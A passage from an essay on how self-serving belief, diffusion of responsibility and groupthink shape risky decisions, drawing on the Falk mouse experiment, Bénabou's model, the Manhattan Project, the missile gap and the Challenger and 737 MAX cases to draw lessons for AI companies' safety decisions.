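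Few of these players would meet the legal standard for wilful blindness that the US Supreme Court set in *Global-Tech*. They knew of an even chance of hurting someone, not a high probability, and most of them took no deliberate step to avoid learning more. An AI company has many ways to remain ignorant besides refusing to test a model. It may run the test but make little effort to bring out the dangerous ability, and its report would look much like one from a thorough test that found nothing.

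### Harm that would happen anyway

A person can understand a harm accurately and still feel excused if it seems likely to happen whatever he does. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering people €10 to agree to the killing of a mouse. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed before they chose. They learned only afterwards that laboratories had no use for these healthy mice and would have killed them all without the experiment.

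Of the 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took money to let it die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others were choosing. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice would die. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and all the mice died. The difference between the two percentages was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

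In a group of eight, a person who refuses the €10 saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, in which case she is pivotal. Suppose she would feel the death of the eight mice as a loss worth €40. If she is certain that she is pivotal, refusing prevents a €40 loss and costs her €10, so she refuses. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is pivotal, refusing prevents an expected loss of only €8, so she takes the money. In general, she takes the money if the loss multiplied by her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal is no more than €10.

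Each person who takes the money makes it less likely that anyone else's choice will decide the outcome, which gives others a reason to take it too. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of people would have agreed to kill eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone, and that about 14% would refuse whatever the others did.

The participants who took the money did tend to think they were unlikely to be pivotal. Some of them may have been making excuses, since the experimenters asked about this just after the choice. But in a second experiment, people who took no part and had nothing to excuse made similar predictions. The participants overestimated how much their refusal would matter, so more accurate beliefs would have led to more killing. About half thought there was more than a 10% chance that the seven others would all refuse, but given how many took the money, the true chance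 was around 0.2%.

The second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and people were again more selfish in groups. When they played a second time, those in groups became even more selfish, while on average those deciding alone did not. In another version, people chose one after another, and once they learned that someone before them had taken the money, hardly anyone refused it.

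Falk and colleagues compare this with the British government's defence of arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling, other Western countries with fewer scruples would take its place. AI staff who expect a catastrophe but stay in their jobs often reason the same way. The experiment tested only the simpler claim that the harm would happen anyway, because no participant could treat the mice better than the others would.

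### Denial that spreads through a group

In the mouse experiment, other people's choices made it easier to excuse a harmful act. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models mathematically how one person's denial can make the truth harder for others to face. The members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each can accept it or explain it away. Each member then decides how much to invest, and the outcome depends on what everyone invests. While they wait for the outcome, members who expect success enjoy looking forward to it, and those who expect failure dread it. Denial spares them the dread but leads them to make a worse decision.

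An example with invented numbers shows why denial can spread. Anna and Ben own a business together and receive a true warning that its main project will fail. A partner who accepts the warning stops investing, while one who denies it carries on. Carrying on costs the partner who does it 3 and the other partner 8, because they share the debts. A partner who accepts the warning also suffers dread equal to half their expected loss, while a partner in denial feels none.

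If Ben accepts the warning, Anna loses nothing by accepting it too and would lose 3 by denying it, so she accepts it. If Ben denies the warning, she loses 8 whatever she does. Accepting it would then add 4 in dread, for a total of 12, while denying it would add 3 in wasted investment, for a total of 11, so she is better off denying it. Ben faces the same choice, so they may both accept the warning and lose nothing, or both deny it and lose 11 each.

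Now suppose that Ben, still in denial, is willing to buy Anna's share at full price and take over her debts. She can escape the loss if she sees it coming, so the truth no longer frightens her, and if she denied it she would miss the chance to sell. In Bénabou's model, one person's denial makes other people more likely to deny the truth when that denial harms them, and less likely when it benefits them.

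He also finds that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, and the example shows why. If Ben is a junior partner whose investment costs Anna only 1, accepting the warning would cost her 1.5 and denying it would cost her 4, so she accepts it whatever he thinks. But her decision still costs him 8, so if she were in denial, he would be too. Similarly, an employee may adopt a chief executive's optimism because the alternative is to expect a disaster that he cannot prevent.

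Dissent becomes unwelcome for a similar reason. When both partners are in denial, a colleague who convinces Anna alone raises her loss from 11 to 12. If he convinced both of them before they invested, neither would lose anything. So when a group sets its rules, it may want its members to speak freely, and still resent the person who later does so.

An AI catastrophe would be the kind of harm that makes denial contagious, because nobody could escape it by selling their shares. Employees who doubt their company's commercial prospects may be able to sell to someone more hopeful, so one might expect AI companies to be more realistic about money than about catastrophe. But their leaders publicly warn of catastrophe, which people in complete denial would not do. The model is more useful for explaining narrower beliefs, such as the belief that researchers will solve the safety problem before it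 matters.

### Applying the experiments to AI companies

Applying these findings to boardroom decisions is an inference. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give two reasons why someone might deliberately deploy a dangerous AI system for gain. He might not understand how great the risk is, or might decide by his "own personal calculus" that it was worth taking. The experiments suggest a further possibility, that his interests influence the calculus without his knowing it.

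The belief that safety will be solved in time is a good candidate for motivated reasoning. It concerns the future, so no present fact can refute it, and a developer can always point to some technique that has worked on current models. Debating experience did not make people less biased about which side had the better case, and whether safety research will keep up with AI is a similarly broad judgment.

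Someone who believes that the race is unavoidable may be unbiased. In the mouse experiment, people who thought they could not change the outcome were nearly always right, partly because so many others thought the same. Similarly, if each AI company races because it expects the others to, that expectation helps cause the race. But unlike the participants, companies can talk to each other and watch what the others do. Also, a second person who took the money did no further harm to the mice, whereas in the Armstrong model an extra competitor usually makes disaster more likely.

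The lawsuit experiment is most relevant to a company's belief that it is the careful one. Two companies could look at the same safety record and each sincerely conclude that its own precautions were adequate and its rival's were not. An outsider can detect this kind of error without knowing how dangerous AI is. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken, although nobody can tell from this which ones are, or whether self-interest misled them.

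The debaters were skilled at argument and cared about winning, so they are probably a better guide than the students to how much bias to expect. Their bias was only about 21% of the average in the laboratory studies. To explain the difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may prefer to publish large effects, and that laboratory experimenters may choose topics on which people easily persuade themselves.

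A bias of that size would seldom change the decision whether to build AI. The two sides were 7.2 points apart after moving about equally, so each had shifted by around 3.6 points. A shift of that size would lower an estimated 25% chance of disaster to 21.4%. The benefit needed to justify going ahead would then fall from 33% of the harm to 27%, and the bias would change the decision only if the benefit lay between those two figures.

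The effect could be larger for a founder than for a debater. A debater argues a side for an hour and may take the opposite one in the next round, while a founder may argue the same side for ten years among colleagues who agree with him, and his fortune may depend on it. Expertise does not guarantee protection either. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies the subject, notes research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. On the other hand, companies employ people to challenge their decisions. An executive who misjudges an ordinary product risk may also soon find out, but he gets no such correction about a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

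None of the experiments above measured this bias in people who build AI, but the lawsuit experiment could be adapted to do so. Researchers would give AI professionals the same file of test results from an unreleased model and randomly assign them to argue for or against its release. Half would learn their side before reading the file and half afterwards, and all would then estimate the chance that the model would cause serious harm. If the two sides' estimates differed more among those who learned their side before reading, the extra difference would measure the bias. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing how dangerous the model really was.

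## The atomic bomb project and a rival that was not racing

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to decide what to do when the facts changed, unlike the people in the experiments on self-serving belief, who judged a fixed set of facts. Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 the Allies discovered that Germany was not close to building one, but almost everyone kept working on the project.

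### The fear of a German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and by April 1939 German officials were convening physicists to study its uses. That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, both refugees from Nazi Germany, urged President Roosevelt to support American research. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that until 1942 the Americans thought they were catching up. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the US government spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of the German project.

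Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that a bomb might be possible. He tried to put it out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. He changed his mind after Germany overran Poland, where his wife was trapped. In his essay "Leaving the bomb project" (1985), which Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat recalled that he "worked out a rationale". If Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed their own to make sure that nobody used one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had used this argument "to still my conscience". His wording suggests that he was justifying something he already felt he had to do. But the argument was a good one while Germany might have been building a bomb, and it implied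 that he should stop if Germany was not.

The fear also suited people who wanted a bigger programme. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bomb was due. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. That assumption was prudent, but his conclusion also supported the faster American effort he was asking for.

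### The German decision of 1942

That same month, Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was looking for new weapons and consulted the physicists. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, their leading figure, told a military delegation that he was sceptical. Small-scale research on reactors continued, and historians still argue about its purpose. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, maintains that it was a weapons programme and that the scientists knew it was.

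Whatever its purpose, the German project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942. Park and colleagues measured surviving uranium cubes from Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in April 1945, and simulated the reactor on a computer. They found that it would have needed about twice as much uranium and more than twice as much heavy water to sustain a chain reaction, more of each than Germany had.

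After the war in Europe, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them as they learned of Hiroshima. Walker describes how they settled on an explanation for their failure to build a bomb. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker then suggested that the physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn did not believe this, and Erich Bagge called it absurd. The same caution applies to recollections on the Allied side, including Rotblat's.

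### What the Allies knew, and when

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. Its officers could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not rule it out until someone had explained away all the evidence for it.

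Groves's caution was defensible, because a false alarm would waste money while a missed bomb might destroy London. But almost no evidence he could have obtained before Germany's defeat would have met his standard. Rotblat, who arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory early in 1944, reasoned similarly. He told his interviewer that when he saw how much effort the Americans needed, he realised at once that his fear of the Germans was groundless. He kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

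Official language changed during 1944. In February, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one. Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to search for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg in November. According to HistoryNet, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

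Perhaps few of the scientists heard this promptly. Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote, in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), that the general tried to restrict the news to keep them working. If so, Groves understood that the German threat motivated them, even though the project no longer depended on it.

Deterring Germany from using an atomic bomb had never been the government's only purpose. In May 1943, Groves and other leaders of the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. At the end of December 1944, after Goudsmit had reported, Roosevelt, who was worried by Germany's offensive in the Ardennes, asked Groves whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan.

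### Why almost everyone stayed

Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder than between that surrender and the use of the bomb. In the Armstrong model, a team so far ahead of its rival would take complete precautions. The pace at Los Alamos increased instead, which makes sense only if the staff were by then working for something other than beating Germany.

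Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay, asked why colleagues who had feared Germany did not leave when he did. From conversations at the time and long afterwards, he gathered these explanations:

- The most common was curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about the bomb's use after the test.
- Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They put off their objections until peacetime.
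- Some agreed that the project should stop but feared that leaving would damage their careers.
- Most scientists, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

There is good evidence that curiosity motivated some of the scientists. At the 1954 hearing that ended his access to government secrets, Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that scientists argued about what to do with it only after they had succeeded. He was explaining why he dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, but he said the same had happened with the atomic bomb. This explanation was convenient for him, since his accusers treated his earlier opposition as a sign of disloyalty. Robert Christy, who had no such need to defend himself,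 gave a similar reason for joining the atomic bomb project. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that he found the work more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week and would have followed Oppenheimer "to the ends of the earth".

The war with Japan was a real reason, and it predated the news from Strasbourg. In June 1945, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Rotblat told his interviewer that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds about using the bomb. He blamed the psychology of war, in which he thought people abandon their moral values, and did not accuse them of inventing an excuse.

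Rotblat's claim that most scientists had no scruples is harder to accept. In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb. Only 15% chose to use it in whatever way would be most effective militarily, while 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. It is unclear what the second group meant, since a military demonstration could have been an attack on a city, but they were evidently not indifferent. Chicago had finished most of its work by then and had more time for such questions than Los Alamos, so the poll may be weak evidence of what Rotblat's colleagues there thought.

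Two Los Alamos physicists gave an explanation that is missing from Rotblat's list. In a 1981 BBC interview, Richard Feynman said that he had joined because of the Germans and that it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. Robert Wilson, in whose group Rotblat had worked, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981) that he could not understand why he had not walked away, except that the idea was not in the air. Neither man claimed to have decided that a new reason justified continuing. In Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner has to build a case for a conclusion, but Feynman and Wilson were working with colleagues to a deadline, and nobody asked them to justify staying.

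Secrecy helped keep the question from coming up. When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos showed him a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the officer admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, so his colleagues had no chance to hear that he had thought the matter through and decided to stop.

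Other people saw the Soviet Union as a reason to continue. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein considers the story plausible but a little "too perfect". Groves's testimony at the 1954 hearing supports it, since he said he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. Teller found a different reason, writing to Szilard in July 1945 that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince the world that another war would be fatal.

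### How far Rotblat's departure was a protest

Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944 and later received a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. His own statements suggest that he left because of the Alsos findings, though people often describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. According to The New York Review of Books, he said that Groves's remark had shocked him but that he left because of the news from Strasbourg. He had stayed for about eight months after the remark.

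Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown doubts that he left entirely by choice. As Wellerstein reports Brown's argument, Britain and the United States fell out over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to liberated Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, could simplify matters by removing everyone from his team who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's bomb. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also describes papers that contradict parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown called the true circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's essay suggests, "but no less noble".

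If Brown is right, perhaps no scientist resigned from the Manhattan Project purely because the German threat had gone. But Rotblat did apply the test that his original argument implied, within weeks of learning the facts. Even so, he wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the situation arose again.

### Dissent in Chicago

The scientists who objected in 1945 mostly objected to using the bomb, since by then they had nearly finished building it. On 1 June an official committee advised using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told his Chicago staff about this advice, and a group of them formed a committee under the physicist James Franck (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) called for a demonstration in an uninhabited place. They warned that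 other countries would have the bomb within years and that an arms race was certain without international control. They also recalled that the weapon had been built so fast because of fear of Germany. They expected some people to argue for using it because Congress would want a return on the money already spent.

Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then drafted a petition to the president. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked the president not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war, and 59 people signed it. To attract more support, Szilard softened it to allow the bombs' use if Japan refused detailed public terms of surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), though archives differ slightly on the count. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition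 before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask about a conversation Cherwell had had with Szilard. In his reply, which appears in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (1945), Cherwell remembered Szilard as having "a bee in his bonnet" about the international implications of the work and said he had not taken him very seriously. Neither man answered the argument about an arms race, which proved correct when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

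### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The project's scientists also considered an accident that could have killed everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the air. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost heat, the reaction would spread around the world.

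Hans Bethe soon calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Compton about the problem. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea, and they set this condition for stopping before anyone knew whether the bomb would meet it.

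The best-known calculation is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce at each temperature with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, but by less than a factor of two at the least favourable temperature. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far bigger bomb than any then planned, and even then another source of heat loss would have made ignition harder. But the three physicists called the argument complex, said it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and recommended more work.

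The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first three explosions, so it could not have been used to authorise the July 1945 test, which relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in which he apparently said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, after another writer had repeated it. He said that ignition was impossible and that it had never been a question of probability.

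Bethe was right that the calculation could not have produced such a number. It compares two quantities of energy, and if the losses exceed the gains, there is no fire. But the physicists might have made a mistake or overlooked a reaction, and it was reasonable to ask how likely that was. Weapons scientists did make such a mistake later. Brown notes that the 1954 Bravo hydrogen bomb test greatly exceeded its designed yield. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

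Even if Compton never named a limit, the one Buck attributed to him shows how low a limit people might set on the risk of extinction. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, without counting future generations. Amodei's 25%, which was not for extinction alone, is more than 80,000 times that chance. Compton also had a theory that could settle whether the danger was real, while AI developers have no equation that shows whether a more capable model will escape human control.

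### The missile gap

American officials overestimated a rival again after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap".

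American intelligence agencies had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they had estimated how many its industry could build. From August 1960, American satellites photographed the places where the predicted missiles would have been. In September 1961 the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force's intelligence chief still argued for a higher number. Historians now put the true number at about four.

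Several groups gained from the mistake. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and usually gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. Manufacturers won contracts, John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Khrushchev gained prestige from missiles he did not have. These interests do not prove that anyone lied, and Air Force officers may have believed their figures as sincerely as the debaters believed theirs.

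The build-up continued after Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned his remark, and Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles the following month. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 of the new Minuteman type. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. His planners had prepared for what the Soviet Union might build. By 1967 it was building hundreds of missiles and had become the rival they had imagined. Walker sees a similar sequence in the 1940s, since he doubts that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American bomb.

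### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel is that an AI company founded to stay ahead of a particular rival, and organised around that aim, can, like Los Alamos, still have staff, money and half-finished work when the rival falls behind. Its leaders should be able to say what evidence about the rival would make them slow down, who looks for that evidence and who hears about it. Groves controlled all three, and he set the standard of evidence for slowing down close to certainty.

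The wartime setting limits the comparison. The Allies were fighting a government that was murdering millions of people, and a mistaken pause could have lost them the war. AI developers compete mainly for customers and influence, although some describe the contest with China as a matter of national survival. The bomb's makers also intended it to kill people, whereas AI developers hope the catastrophe they describe will not happen, so the calculation of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel than the bombing of Hiroshima.

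Soldiers could also capture German laboratories and scientists, and so establish that Germany was not racing. An AI company knows its competitors exist because they sell their models. It may still misjudge how close they are, as happened with the missile estimates. Claims about a foreign government's intentions are also harder to check than a count of launchers.

Finally, the Manhattan Project had one employer. If the American government had stopped in December 1944, no other country would have had a bomb by the following summer, so the argument that others would do the work anyway was weak for the project as a whole. It was stronger for individual physicists, whose colleagues could take over their work. If an AI company stops today, several others will continue, which gives its leaders an excuse that Groves did not have. But their employees can resign and say why in public, as some have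 done. Rotblat had to pretend he was going home to be nearer his wife.

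## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX: warnings inside engineering organisations

Few people at Los Alamos heard a colleague argue for stopping work. But the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers urged managers who could have delayed the launch to do so. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. The flight was the 25th shuttle launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Boeing staff also raised doubts about the 737 MAX airliner, years before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people.

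### The damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep burning gas from escaping. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that the seals had failed in a joint near the bottom of the right booster.

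From December 1982 NASA listed the O-ring seals as "Criticality 1", a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Gas damaged the rings on several flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and engineers later found jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first.

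Later that year, another flight came back with an eroded secondary ring, which meant that the primary ring had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

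They would not have learned of the problem from NASA's routine reports either. Every project had to log the anomalies from each flight, but the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as one.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, 27°F colder than any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would harden the rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, its joints opened slightly, and the rings had to seal the gap within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a hardened ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Tests suggested that the secondary ring could seal the gap during the first 170 milliseconds but was less likely to after that. If a stiff primary ring sealed too slowly, the secondary might be too late to help.

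At 8.45 that evening, Thiokol staff in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, agreed.

Someone on the call objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so the cold did not seem to be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

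Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then approved the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed. When Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked for comments and heard none.

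Meanwhile, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had been arguing with Mulloy. McDonald said he would not want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. At about 11.30, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings.

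In the morning, inspectors measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the lower part of the right booster. They did not report the reading, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

The Rogers Commission thought the officials who made the final decision would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all this. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

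### The burden of proof

Marshall normally required Thiokol to prove that a booster was ready to fly, but that night Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove it was not. Lund testified that he recognised the change only several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Nobody could have proved that this launch would fail, but the engineers could still have been right that the risk was terrible. Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the six joints had held, so anyone who had "proved" that cold seals always failed would have been wrong. Suppose that each joint had a 5% chance of failing in the cold. The chance that at least one would fail, and perhaps destroy the shuttle, would be about 26%, yet all six would hold on most flights.

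When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Doubt about the seals would have delayed the launch under Marshall's usual rule, but once the rule changed, the launch could go ahead despite the same doubt, though nobody had misreported any measurements. When an AI company shortens its safety testing, staff who want to delay a release face a similar difficulty, because they have less time to find the proof their managers may demand.

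### Two estimates of the risk

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

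The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely. Someone who initially thought the managers' estimate and the 1 in 100 estimate were equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

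Feynman also objected to the claim that the rings had a safety factor of three, which was based on the worst erosion having gone only a third of the way to failure. The rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something the engineers did not understand.

### Normalisation of deviance or a knowing gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She blamed the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no visible harm. Engineers see damage that the design did not allow for, investigate it, and find a reason to tolerate it, such as the backup O-ring. The shuttle flies again and returns safely. When worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted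 instead of with the original design.

On this account, people can follow the rules at every step, since NASA's rules allowed managers to waive a launch constraint. Vaughan thought the schedule had influenced what people at NASA considered normal long before anyone had to choose between the schedule and the crew's safety.

On a rival reading, the managers understood the danger and took the risk to avoid a delay. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that Thiokol's managers and Marshall's alike "had known (or should have known)" about the danger in the joints. That wording does not settle the dispute, because it covers both recklessness and negligence.

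Some of the most damning facts fit both readings. Mulloy may have kept quiet about the O-rings on the call to Aldrich because he was gambling and wanted to conceal the risk, or because he thought his staff had settled the question. He told the Commission that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management because no launch rule was at stake. By contrast, there was a launch rule about weather in the recovery area.

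Better evidence, which supports Vaughan's account, comes from before the disaster, when nobody yet had deaths to explain. The Commission concluded from letters and memos of the time, and from later testimony, that Marshall's booster managers believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. The engineers had accepted some of this reasoning too. Boisjoly, who had no obvious wish to gamble with the crew, testified that one of his charts explained why Thiokol had continued to fly, and that test results had reassured him about launches in normal conditions.

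But normalisation explains complacency about familiar damage better than it explains the decision to launch in unfamiliar cold. Thiokol first recommended the conventional course, which was to stay within the range of past flights. If Marshall's managers had simply followed habit, they would have asked Thiokol to prove that the seals would work at 26°F.

They also held evidence of danger to a stricter standard than evidence of safety. Mulloy was reassured by two tests at 30°F, although these had used a test device rather than a real joint. Soot from real flights did not convince him that cold was dangerous. This double standard is a mark of motivated reasoning. Lund did not notice that the burden of proof had moved, which fits Kunda's account of such reasoning.

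Vaughan's theory therefore seems strongest as an explanation of the years before the launch, and motivated reasoning seems strongest for the final night. There is less evidence that managers gambled deliberately. A private note from a manager who expected a seal to fail would be strong evidence of a gamble, but the correspondence the Commission described is evidence against it.

### The 737 MAX and the aim of avoiding simulator training

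Airbus was selling the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul airliner with more efficient engines, and Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes tremendous financial pressure to compete with Airbus. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgments may partly reflect their politics, but it quotes Boeing's documents extensively.

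The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It acted on readings from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

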